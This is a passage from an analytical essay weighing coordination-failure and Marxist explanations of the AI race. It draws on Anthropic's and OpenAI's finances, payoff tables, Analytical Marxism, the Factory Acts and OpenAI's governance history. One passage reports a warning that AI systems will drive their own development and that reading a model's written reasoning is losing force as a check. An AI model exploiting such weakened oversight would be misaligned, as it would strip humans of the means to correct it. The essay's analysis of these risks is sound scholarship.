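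Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, because it had to disclose its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the version filed on 2 November. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. It had also committed to about $895 billion of future payments, almost all for computing. By 10 November the total was $900.9 billion, spread over the years to 2045. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, and Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

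A year of revenue at the third-quarter rate would come to $68 billion, less than the $70.7 billion due. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the machines. Its customers have promised much less. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments, and also that it expects its growth to slow.

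An example shows how such promises turn a slowdown into a solvency problem. Two firms each have revenue of 100 a year and spend 80 of it on computing. One rents its machines by the month. The other expected its revenue to grow by half every year, so it signed contracts to pay 80 in the first year, 120 in the second and 180 in the third. Both then stop improving their models, and their revenue stays at 100.

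| Year | Firm that rents by the month | Firm with contracts | Firm with contracts, if revenue had grown as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| 2 | +20 | −20 | +30 |
| 3 | +20 | −80 | +45 |

The firm that rents can stay as it is indefinitely, but the firm with contracts is 80 in the red after three years, even though it has lost no customers and has no more staff. Its managers may be just as cautious as the other firm's, but the deficit prevents them from acting on that caution.

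Anthropic chose to sign its long contracts for computing, but renting at short notice was expensive. Rijo reports that the company blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations and $5.0 billion of computing that it had rented at short notice, at a price well above that of similar machines under its long contracts. A developer that rented month to month to keep its freedom to slow down would therefore pay more than its rivals for the same work, like the manufacturer who keeps the old method.

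A computing contract also makes training the next model look cheap. In the first half of 2026, by Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to research and develop future models, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. A pause in training would save most of the computing bill if Anthropic could hand the machines back. If it has to pay for them anyway, a pause saves nothing unless customers buy the spare capacity.

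Still, Anthropic is a long way from insolvency. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, and that its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive. Its sale of shares then brought in a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If revenue never rose above its third-quarter level, the company would take in about $288 billion by the end of 2030, which with its $212 billion of cash makes $500 billion. After paying the $451.6 billion, it would have about $49 billion left for more than four years of salaries and everything else. That is very tight, but the company would not run short of cash for years. For now, the pressure on Anthropic comes from the bills it can foresee, and it could afford to pause for some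 months.

OpenAI has less financial room. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* ("OpenAI is trapped in growth", 2026) reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, 80 per cent more than it forecast in January, and another $40 billion next year. It cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and by 6 November it had raised about $11 billion, enough to cover about three months of that cash use. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) puts its operating loss in the latest quarter at $13.5 billion, more than Anthropic has lost since it was founded.

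OpenAI released GPT-6.2 only on 17 November, so the model's poor reception can't explain the flat October. Both reports nevertheless trace the stall largely to that reception, which would suggest that a developer loses its income as soon as its newest model disappoints. Customers didn't complain that the model lacked intelligence. Huxiu quotes early users who found it almost unusable for complicated work, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that it was very smart but that the company still had a lot to do to make it easy to work with. A developer might keep its customers for some time by making existing models more convenient, which is less dangerous than making them more capable.

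The contracts also change the game between developers. In the assurance game, each developer gets 3 if both slow and 2 if both race. Suppose each has signed contracts that reduce its payoff from slowing by 2, whatever the other does. Each now gets 1 if both slow and still gets 2 if both race. Racing is now the better choice whatever the rival does, and both firms prefer a joint race to a joint pause. They no longer have a coordination problem, but the danger to everyone else remains. In practice, a joint pause might reduce their payoffs by less than 2, because customers would have no better model to leave for, and the companies that own the data centres could agree to postpone payments during the pause. Without a clause postponing payments, an agreement to pause that looked attractive before the contracts might not look attractive after them.

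Shareholders exert a weaker kind of pressure. Anthropic sold its shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. To earn 10 per cent a year, an investor needs the company to be worth about $2.4 trillion in five years. If the market then valued it at 20 times its profit, it would need a profit of about $120 billion a year. Clark Randall, in Jacobin's *Anthropic’s IPO Is a Bid to Manufacture Confidence* (2026), argues that AI companies depend on such unknowns, and that ordinary accounting will begin to matter only when investors know what the companies are worth.

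But Anthropic could survive disappointing its shareholders, who could not vote its managers out. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may legally weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the ordinary votes, and a trust with no financial interest chooses most of the directors.

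This insulation makes Anthropic a useful test of the theory. If owners' greed drove the race, a company with such protections should be freer than others to slow down. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, and that its central business plan is recursive self-improvement, without which it expects to lose to its rivals. Marx's manufacturers likewise had to adopt new methods or lose to their competitors. Here the new method is automated research, and whoever has it first can improve everything else faster. But the filing is a prospectus, meant to sell shares, so Anthropic had a reason to present growth as both necessary and likely.

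### Couldry's reading of Pachocki

The sociologist Nick Couldry takes the argument much further in Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026). AI researchers call a system misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers intended. Couldry thinks the companies are misaligned too. He argues that when people develop very powerful computers almost entirely for corporate profit, national economic competition and abstract efficiency, the result is bound to conflict with the goals of human life, including staying alive. In his view, AI already preys on people by taking nearly everything they have written or made as training material.

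Couldry builds the argument on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*. Pachocki warns that AI systems will increasingly drive their own development, and that OpenAI is losing one of its main ways of checking them, reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Couldry finds these warnings credible and thinks that in a reasonable world they would be enough to halt development. Pachocki proposed only to pace self-improvement, which Couldry attributes to economic competitiveness, quoting Pachocki's statement that self-improvement "is the only way to remain at the AI frontier".

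The quotation contains a small but important inaccuracy. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He was explaining his company's choice of research, and did not mention profit or the economy. He immediately added that he did not think a great acceleration was the right thing for researchers to do collectively. In the rest of his essay, he calls for more than Couldry reports. He wants compulsory safety standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until those standards exist. He also believes that no developer knows enough about alignment and monitoring to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

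Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to train smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI, for example by securing computer systems before attackers get to them. This reason is not commercial either. All of this fits the coordination account better than Couldry's, because Pachocki describes a company doing what it must to keep its place, on a path he does not think everyone should take.

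Another part of the essay supports Couldry better. Pachocki recalls that around 2017 OpenAI's researchers saw that larger computers reliably produced better AI. They concluded that they needed far more computing power than they had planned if they were to stay at the frontier and influence what AGI does to the world. Only investors could pay for such computers, and OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, later changed its legal form to attract them. Researchers who don't care about money can therefore still come under the compulsion to accumulate, because what they do care about costs billions.

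Three weeks after Couldry's essay, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release that autumn. Couldry acknowledges that this counts against him, but he doubts that companies would make such decisions under greater pressure, such as on the eve of a $2 trillion share sale. He may be right, but the decision shows that the compulsion to grow leaves a company some choice. The decision may also have caused some of OpenAI's growth shortfall in October, which would be the kind of penalty Marx describes, though the link is a guess.

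### Whether the fault is in the technology

In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (August 2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders also blame capitalism, but they draw the opposite conclusion about speed. They sort complaints about AI into two groups. Some are technical, such as models mixing up facts or falling for simple tricks, and developers have worked hard on these. Others depend on incentives, such as how companies share out the gains and the energy costs, and whether they pay publishers for their content. The same AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or let the managers of her practice give her five times as many patients and dismiss four of her colleagues.

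Schneier and Sanders think that developers leave models flattering and overconfident for commercial reasons, because users like them that way. They also think that constantly retraining ever larger models is a corporate decision, not a technical necessity. Chinese companies, working under a different system and with worse chips, make smaller models and give them away. Swiss public institutions have built a model on licensed data.

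They then argue that proposals to pause AI research mistake a social problem for a technical one. In their view, society should steer AI towards public benefit rather than slow it, by making companies pay for their energy use and environmental damage, taxing profits, enforcing competition law, and obliging directors to serve others besides majority shareholders.

But some dangers don't fit into either group. A model that can break into a hospital's computers can do so whether a company, a ministry or a university owns it, and giving it away lets more people try. Distributing the gains more fairly would not make it safer. Schneier and Sanders's distinction works well for problems of who gets what, but it doesn't help us decide how fast to increase an ability that is dangerous in anyone's hands. People can also blame capitalism for AI's harms without wanting a slowdown. Couldry disagrees with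 Schneier and Sanders about slowing down, though they share much of the diagnosis.

Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of the journalist Garrison Lovely's book *Obsolete*, describes three camps in the AI debate. Worriers fear that AGI will be catastrophic, accelerationists want it as soon as possible, and critics doubt that anyone can build it. Lovely calls himself a reformer. He argues that "competitive pressure, concentrated power, and a staggering lack of accountability" cause both present harms, such as chatbots that encourage teenagers to kill themselves, and possible future catastrophes.

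The Moloch account explains the race by the first item on that list, competitive pressure, and leaves out the other two. His position has the advantage of making the two explanations compatible, but it also makes it harder to say how much of the race each one explains.

### Why AI, and why in this decade

Losses on OpenAI's scale are consistent with explaining the AI race by the pursuit of profit. Firms spend money in the hope of getting more back later, sometimes years later, and that hope can be mistaken. Many people who bought British railway shares in the 1840s for profit lost their money. The explanation would be seriously weakened if investors kept putting money in after they stopped expecting a return. Something closer to the opposite happened to OpenAI this autumn, when its growth stalled and its investors hesitated.

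A harder objection is that the pressure to accumulate is too general to explain the AI race by itself. Capitalists were under the same pressure in 1996, and it acts on brewers as well as on AI companies, but the race started recently and in one industry.

The best answer to "why AI?" is that AGI would reduce costs in almost every business, whereas better brewing equipment, for example, reduces them only for brewers. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", and Jacobin's review quotes Lovely's description of it as a machine that "produces labor itself" rather than goods or services. Labour receives roughly half of the world's income, a larger market than any other investment offers, so even a small part of it would repay the trillions that companies are investing.

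Marx's own theory complicates this answer. He held that profit comes from workers, who produce more value than they receive in wages, while machines only pass on the value that went into making them. Each firm gains by replacing its workers before its rivals do, but if every firm did this, the source of profit would disappear. Readers who reject his theory of value can still see a problem, since people without wages can't buy much. Either way, capitalists would face a coordination failure of their own, in which each does what none would want all of them to do.

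Pachocki's account of 2017 explains the timing, which the theory does not. In 1996 an investor had little reason to think that a hundred times as much money would buy a much better AI. Once researchers found that performance improved steadily with computing power, a company could buy progress and estimate how much money it needed. Accumulation then explains why the sums became so large and why no company can easily stop adding to them. It doesn't explain the discovery, or why OpenAI's founders were looking for it before there was any profit in sight.

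The same process may now be extending to research. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, because AI agents do much of the work. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took agents between four and eight hours. But each such improvement lets a company buy, by the machine-hour, a little more of the inventive work that used to depend on scarce scientists.

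### Why most industries do not gamble with catastrophe

If the pursuit of profit leads AI companies to risk a disaster, it should do the same in other industries, but most profitable industries don't seem to run such a risk. Airlines compete fiercely and are very safe, partly because the people in danger are their customers. A passenger who fears a crash can choose another airline, so airlines have a competitive reason to be careful. A customer who chooses a less dangerous AI model is no safer from a catastrophe that another company's model causes, and has little reason to pay more for it.

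Most firms also can't do damage far beyond what they are worth, and insurers usually notice when one can. American insurers in the 1950s would not cover the full cost of a nuclear accident, and power companies would not build reactors without cover. In 1957 Congress had to cap their liability and promise public money above what private insurers would pay. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the whole insurance industry together might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The lack of insurance held up nuclear power until the state intervened, whereas Anthropic listed a similar gap as one risk among many and sold $81 billion of shares.

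Law accounts for much of the remaining difference. Marx thought that capital would pay no attention to workers' health "unless under compulsion from society", and he wrote a long chapter on the Factory Acts, which limited the working day in England. Owners who had predicted that the Acts would ruin them went on making profits. The safety of flying and of medicines also depends on rules that companies didn't write. On this view, capitalist industries are mostly safe because governments have made them so, and AI is dangerous partly because it is too new for governments to have done the same.

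Some industries did gamble, even with regulators watching. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks borrowed heavily to buy risky assets, and much of the cost fell on people who had never dealt with them. In July 2007 Charles Prince, the head of Citigroup, said of the lending boom that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance", though he expected trouble when the boom ended. Like the AI developers, the banks had rivals who would take the business if they held back and investors who compared their results every quarter, and their potential losses far exceeded what their shareholders stood to lose.

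The comparison with safer industries therefore narrows the left's claim. Profit and competition produce this kind of danger when the harm falls mainly on outsiders, when it could exceed what the firm is worth, and when the law doesn't yet make the firm pay. AI meets the first two conditions by its nature, whoever develops it. The third can change, and the left argues that it hasn't changed faster because companies with trillions at stake have the means and the motive to resist. But a government can also hold back from regulating for its own reasons. Mills quotes President Trump's explanation for refusing to slow AI down, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", which is about beating other countries as much as about anyone's profits.

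## Where the two accounts agree and where they make different predictions

Marx's capitalist is in much the same position as Alexander's fish farmer, so the coordination account and the left's account of the AI race might seem to be the same theory in different words.

### Potters and mill owners

The Staffordshire potters who petitioned in 1863 were in a multipolar trap. Any owner who sent the children home early would have made fewer plates with the same kilns and lost orders to his neighbours. The following year, Parliament gave them the law they wanted by extending the Factory Acts to the potteries. *Chapters 9-11 Exploitation*, a present-day Marxist guide, argues that every capitalist "must take part in this race to the bottom" or lose his profits to someone else. Alexander's clothing manufacturer faces the same pressure.

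The footnote in *Capital Volume One* where Marx quotes the petition also describes a case from 1871 that fits Alexander's account less well. When the price of cotton rose, the mill owners of Blackburn agreed to shorten working hours for a fixed period. The richer owners, who both spun yarn and wove cloth, used the lower output to expand at the expense of the smaller ones, and made large profits. The small owners then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised them money for the campaign.

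The agreement had a loophole, as a coordination theorist would point out, but the owners were also unequal before they agreed to anything, and the small ones ended up allied with their employees against other owners. A pause among AI developers could have the same result if the richest used it to buy up data centres.

A few sentences before he turns to competition, Marx gives a different reason why owners ignore the harm they do. He thinks the prospect of humanity dying out affects capital about as much as the chance that the earth will fall into the sun. In every stock-market swindle, he writes, everybody knows that the crash must come, but each hopes it will fall on his neighbour after he has got his own money out. These speculators expect other people to bear the loss, which is an externality. Competition doesn't trap them, so they would have no use for an agreement to stop.

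### Marx rewritten with game theory

In the late 1970s and the 1980s, a group of academics tried to find out how much of Marx would survive if they restated him with modern logic and mathematics. The economist John Roemer collected their essays in *Analytical Marxism* (1986). The political theorist Jon Elster had made the case for game theory in *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), and he restated it in Roemer's book. He thought Marxists relied on functional explanations, which he considered bad, and neglected game theory.

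The bad kind is functional explanation, which accounts for something by its useful effects. Marxists have said, for example, that capitalism has unemployment because capital needs a reserve of jobless people to keep wages down. Roemer objects that nobody in a competitive economy looks after the needs of capital, because each employer pursues his own interests. Elster adds that capital is not an actor "with eyes that see and hands that move". Carrigan accused Tegmark of much the same mistake in treating Moloch as a real force.

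Elster also insists that benefiting from something is different from causing it. Marx believed that the ruling classes deliberately kept English and Irish workers hostile to each other. Elster thinks it more likely that the prejudice arose by itself, as a comfort to badly treated people, and that employers merely gained from it. The same distinction applies to the left's charge that talk of Moloch hides who profits from AI. Such talk may well have that effect, but Alexander wrote his essay in 2014, before OpenAI existed, so he can't have written it because it suited OpenAI's executives. That it suits them could help explain why executives like the word now.

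The good kind of Marxist explanation uses game theory. Elster's *One Hundred Years of Marxist Social Science*, in the London Review of Books, credits Marx with a talent for finding sensible individual choices that add up to disaster. For instance, each employer wants low wages for his own workers and high wages for everyone else's, because those workers are his customers. Employers cannot all have this at once.

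Marx's theory of the falling rate of profit has the same form. Suppose farms pay for everything in grain. A farm uses up 40 tonnes as seed and equipment, pays its workers 40 tonnes for 100 hours of work, and harvests 120 tonnes. It makes 40 tonnes of profit on an outlay of 80, a rate of 50 per cent. Marx measured such amounts in hours of labour. The 100 hours of work add 80 tonnes to the 40 used up, so each tonne represents 1.25 hours. Seed and equipment, wages, and profit therefore come to 50 hours each.

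A new method uses 120 tonnes of seed and equipment, worth 150 hours of labour, and yields 300 tonnes with the same workers. Each farmer adopts it because it cuts the cost of a tonne of grain by a fifth. On Marx's reasoning, once all of them have adopted it, they make the same 50 hours of profit on an outlay of 200 hours, so the rate of profit falls to 25 per cent. Each farmer has acted sensibly, but all are worse off, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

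The argument is flawed because the new method also reduces the labour needed to produce each tonne of grain. The 100 hours now produce 180 tonnes beyond the 120 used up, so a tonne represents only 0.56 hours, and the outlay is 89 hours instead of 200. Counted in grain, the farm makes 140 tonnes of profit on an outlay of 160, which is 87.5 per cent. The rate would be below 50 per cent only if wages more than doubled. In 1961 the economist Nobuo Okishio proved more generally that if real wages stay the same, a method that cuts firms' costs cannot lower the general rate of profit. Elster writes that Marx's argument leaks "like a sieve", though he and Roemer both value the pattern of reasoning.

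It is easier to claim than to show that competitors, including AI developers, are ruining one another, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model an AI race can leave both firms richer.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied to Elster in the same issue of *Theory and Society* (volume 11, issue 4, 1982), and Roemer's book includes Cohen's defence of functional explanation. Cohen's example is an industry in which factories grow and large factories are cheaper to run. We can have good evidence that they grew because size saves money before we know how this came about, just as someone who has never heard of oxygen can know that a match lit because he struck it. The managers may have foreseen the savings, or some owners may have expanded for prestige and competition then drove out those who hadn't. Cohen gave game theory a smaller role than Elster did. He thought it could help explain how particular class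 struggles go, but that the class best able to develop technology wins in the long run.

Cohen's prestige-seeking owners suggest a better version of the left's explanation than one based on greed. Suppose ten people found AI laboratories, some for money, some for fame, and some because they fear that somebody worse will get there first. If investors back only the laboratories that grow fastest, then after a few rounds of funding only the fast ones will survive, whatever their founders wanted. The pursuit of profit would then explain the race even if no founder cared about profit, and interviews with executives would not reveal this. Elster objects to such arguments because social conditions usually change too quickly for selection to take full effect. His objection has some force here, because the race is only about a decade old and few firms have led it.

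Other Marxists disliked the project. The economist Ernest Mandel found it odd for a doctrine that treats history as class struggle to reduce everything to individuals, and Spectre's *Dilemmas of Analytical Marxism* (2023) renews the criticism in response to recent attempts to revive the school. In *Marxism and Methodological Individualism*, Levine, Sober and Wright also doubt that social explanations must always reduce to individuals, but they sympathise with the idea that Marxism is distinctive for its claims about the world rather than for its method. If that idea is right, a Marxist can accept the payoff tables in the literature on AI races and still object to what they leave out.

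### Where the payoffs come from

Game theorists usually take what players want as given. Elster admits that Marxists are right to ask why people want what they do. But he replies that explaining choices by wants is useful even if the wants remain unexplained, much as a doctor can treat an infection without knowing where the patient caught it.

The historian Robert Brenner, in Roemer's collection, gives an example of how one might explain the payoffs. He points out that for most of history peasants had little reason to specialise, trade and cut costs, which Adam Smith thought people did naturally. Peasants had their own land and tools, and a family that could feed itself sensibly grew a bit of everything and sold what was left over. Only producers who have to buy their tools and food must sell at a competitive price, and so must keep cutting costs. On this view, neighbouring farmers start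 racing each other only after property has changed hands.

An AI laboratory with a guaranteed budget would be a little like the peasant family, even if it had the same rivals as a laboratory that pays for its computers with sales revenue.

Property rules can determine whether there is a dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma between developers A and B, if one races while the other slows, the one that races gets 4 and the one that slows gets 1. If a law made the winner hand over 1.5 of its gains to the loser, each would get 2.5.

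| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| A races | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 2 |

A now does better by slowing whether B slows (3 against 2.5) or races (2.5 against 2), so it doesn't need a promise from B or inspections of B's offices. The developers and their technology are the same as before, so the earlier incentive to race came partly from who keeps the winnings, not just from competition.

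Someone who blames coordination failure could also propose this law, but the original payoff table doesn't suggest it or show who would oppose it. The left's focus on where payoffs come from is most useful here, if somebody can change them. In *Of Marx and Moloch*, a former socialist writing about poverty warns that understanding a problem's root cause doesn't necessarily lead to a better solution. If no government will make AI companies share their gains, an agreement that accepts the existing payoffs may be more practical.

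### What to expect if each account is right

The accounts also differ over who loses. In a coordination failure all the developers lose, so none should object if all are stopped. If the race serves capital, some people benefit from it and will defend it. The coordination account also applies more widely, since any rivals can fall into a multipolar trap, while the coercive laws of competition operate only under capitalism.

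| What changes | If a coordination failure drives the race | If capital accumulation drives the race |
|---|---|---|
| Developers no longer need profit | They keep racing if each still wants to be first | They slow down |
| An enforceable agreement is on offer | They sign it and want it policed | They weaken it, evade it or refuse it |
| Only one firm is left | It stops hurrying | It hurries less, but its investors still want growth |
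| The rivals are states | They race much as companies do | They race less, unless they must accumulate too |
| A law would slow everyone at once | Hardly any developer resists | Those who profit most from the race resist |

A single nonprofit among commercial rivals is a weak test of the predictions in the first row, because it has to compete with them for engineers and chips. A fair test requires a race in which no competitor depends on sales or investors.

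The history of the Factory Acts supports both columns of the second row. Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 but voted no money to enforce them, and owners ignored them. The Act of 1833 limited workers aged 13 to 18 in the textile mills to twelve hours a day, but it let owners schedule those hours at any time between 5:30 a.m. and 8:30 p.m. and split them up as they liked. Owners moved young workers in and out in relays, and in 1844 the factory inspectors told the Home Secretary that they could not check who had worked how long. Some of the owners who had obeyed the Act were petitioning Parliament about the "immoral competition" of those who broke it.

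The same law produced both cheats and people who wanted it enforced. How the cheats behave once inspection works should be better evidence. If they cheated only for fear of being undercut, they should stop objecting when nobody can undercut them.

Mill owners also fought the 1833 Act. They campaigned for years to lower the age at which workers lost its protections for children, and in 1835 the government gave way and proposed to cut the age from 13 to 12, but the House of Commons refused. The Act bound their British competitors too, so their opposition seems to count against the coordination account. A defender of that account could answer that the Act didn't bind foreign mills. American AI companies can likewise argue that a US law wouldn't bind Chinese companies, so an agreement that leaves out a serious rival is a poor test of either account.

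The number of firms in the race does little to distinguish the two accounts. In most of the formal models, a race with fewer firms is safer, and Marx's account also implies that pressure eases when rivals disappear. Only the case of a single firm could separate the two accounts. If a monopolist kept spending everything it could on speed, coordination failure would not easily explain it. Capitalism would not necessarily be the cause either, since a founder who badly wanted to build AGI might do the same without any investors.

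For states, the answer depends on whether governments without private companies have raced as hard as companies do, and on whether those governments were really free of the need to accumulate capital. Some Marxists say they were not, and describe the Soviet Union as state capitalist.

The last row may be the easiest to observe. The heads of the biggest American laboratories have called for a slower pace, as the coordination account predicts, but calling for restraint commits them to little while no law is in prospect. Their response to a bill that bound every serious developer, with inspectors to enforce it, would show which of them meant it. Investors, chip makers and the owners of data centres would have to take a position too, and they have no safety worries of their own to weigh against lost sales.

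### Explanations that nothing could refute

Careless defenders of either account can make it fit any result. Nobody can see the developers' payoffs directly, so a coordination theorist can choose payoffs that fit whatever happened. A race then counts as a failure to coordinate, a slowdown as a success, and the rejection of a good agreement as proof of distrust. The word Moloch makes this easier, because Alexander applied it to so many things that almost any bad outcome can count as an example.

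The coordination account makes definite predictions only if it rules out some behaviour. It predicts that developers will not refuse an agreement that covers every serious rival, that inspectors can check, and that would leave them better off by their own reckoning. It also predicts that a developer with no close rival will not sacrifice safety for speed. If developers repeatedly did either, distrust would no longer be an adequate explanation.

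The left's account can be made to fit the evidence just as easily. On this account, AI companies that oppose regulation are protecting their profits, and those that ask for it want to shut out smaller competitors. A company that withholds a dangerous model is protecting its brand. A nonprofit that races has picked up the habits of the capitalist society around it, and a state that races must really be capitalist. Cohen, himself a Marxist, criticised this kind of reasoning in theories of the capitalist state. Laws that favour employers count as evidence for the theory, but so do welfare payments and trade union rights, because someone can always argue that they help capitalism indirectly. Elster adds that theorists can choose whichever period suits their argument, so they can claim that whatever hurts capital this year helps it in the long run.

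The left should therefore predict that laboratories which need neither customers nor investors will not race as hard as those that do. It should also predict that companies with huge debts to data-centre owners will not accept a costly slowdown unless governments, workers or the public force them to. Couldry comes closer than most to making such predictions, because he doubts that a company under greater pressure would hold back a model as OpenAI did. A developer that withheld a finished model on safety grounds in the weeks before selling its shares would prove him wrong.

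## Nonprofit, state-run and open-source developers

If the need for profit drives the AI race, a developer that doesn't need profit should race less hard. OpenAI's history is the longest test of this prediction, because it began as a charity and became a company in stages, explaining its reasons for most of them.

### OpenAI as a charity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with no products to sell. Its stated goal was to advance digital intelligence "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". According to OpenAI (2024), it raised $137 million in cash donations and received computing credits and discounts from cloud companies. This support seemed enough while its researchers believed progress depended more on good ideas than on supercomputers.

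OpenAI worried in its 2018 charter that late-stage AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that don't care who wins take every precaution, so the promise could have ended the race between OpenAI and a rival it trusted. But OpenAI kept the right to decide which rivals shared its values, and the promise didn't cover reckless rivals. The charter also commits OpenAI to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because it says advocacy alone would not give OpenAI enough influence. So a laboratory without shareholders or customers had already decided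 it had to keep up with the leaders. The coordination account explains that decision better than the pursuit of profit.

### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new company, OpenAI LP, which could raise money from investors and offer employees a financial stake, as start-ups do. OpenAI (2019) said it had decided to scale up much faster than planned and would need billions of dollars for computing and talented people. It estimated at the time that building AGI would cost about $10 billion, 73 times what its donors had given in cash.

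OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company, and investors agreed in writing that the mission came before their returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the cap exists because the company would otherwise have an incentive to seek unlimited gains and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

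The threshold formula for racing, *W*/(*W* + *D*), shows how a profit cap could reduce the incentive to race. Investors who could win $10 trillion (*W*) and lose $1 trillion (*D*) would rather build than pause at any risk of catastrophe up to 91 per cent. Capping their winnings at $1 trillion lowers that threshold to 50 per cent, and capping them at $100 billion lowers it to 9 per cent. A cap therefore has to be low to matter. OpenAI's first investors put in a little over $100 million, and their cap allowed them more than $10 billion. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which would double it in four years. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change.

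In 2019 OpenAI planned to work only on technology, and to decide how to earn a return after it had built safe AGI. But by 2020, in its own words, it "needed to demonstrate that our technology could generate revenue before reaching AGI" to raise more money, so it built its first product. The left's account explains this step better than it explains any other step in OpenAI's history, because OpenAI said it did this to raise money and mentioned no rival.

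Several senior OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021, partly over disagreements about safety, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following year. According to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within days, after what The News International's *OpenAI announces restructuring plan to create public benefit corporation, raise capital* describes as an employee rebellion. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

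According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, concern about product safety or the pace of development did not motivate the board's dismissal of Sam Altman. So although people often remember the episode as a contest in which profit beat safety, it doesn't show whether a nonprofit board would slow a race if it tried.

The reversal of Sam Altman's firing in 2023 shows how little power legal control can give. The board could legally choose the chief executive, but OpenAI's value lay in its researchers, who were free to leave, and in the computers they used, which belonged to Microsoft. The employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a sale that valued the company at $86 billion. Loyalty to Altman and anger at the board for barely explaining its decision may have mattered as much.

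Both accounts can explain why OpenAI's board was weak. If the board had been trying to slow down AI development, OpenAI's employees would have continued the work at Microsoft, so the attempt would have destroyed the company without gaining any time. A critic of capital would add that OpenAI tied its employees' wealth to its growth in 2019 because it couldn't otherwise hire enough good researchers.

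Ilya Sutskever, a founder who had voted to dismiss Altman, left in May 2024, as did Jan Leike, his co-lead on safety research. The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake* reports that departing researchers warned that the company was putting growth ahead of safety.

### The recapitalisation of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it needed more capital than it had imagined. It wrote that investors were willing to provide it but, at this scale, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", meaning ordinary shares without a cap. OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion, which Fortune (2024) calls the largest venture capital round in history. Its rivals already offered ordinary shares. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reports that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group,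 made $22.5 billion conditional on the change.

The two accounts are hard to separate here. Suppose every developer would like to cap its investors' returns, but investors can always move their money to a developer without a cap. A developer with a cap then has to drop it or fall behind, as in any multipolar trap. But the trap exists only because developers depend on private investors. If they all drew on a public fund instead, none would fall behind by keeping its cap.

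OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, objected, and OpenAI withdrew that part of the plan. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions on which the state allowed the rest. The nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors. Directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk rules would allow it. California Attorney General Rob Bonta also secured a commitment that OpenAI would stay in the state, according to California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*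 (2025).

The officials obtained these conditions because the law already treated OpenAI's assets as belonging to a charity, which gave them leverage they did not have over Google or Meta.

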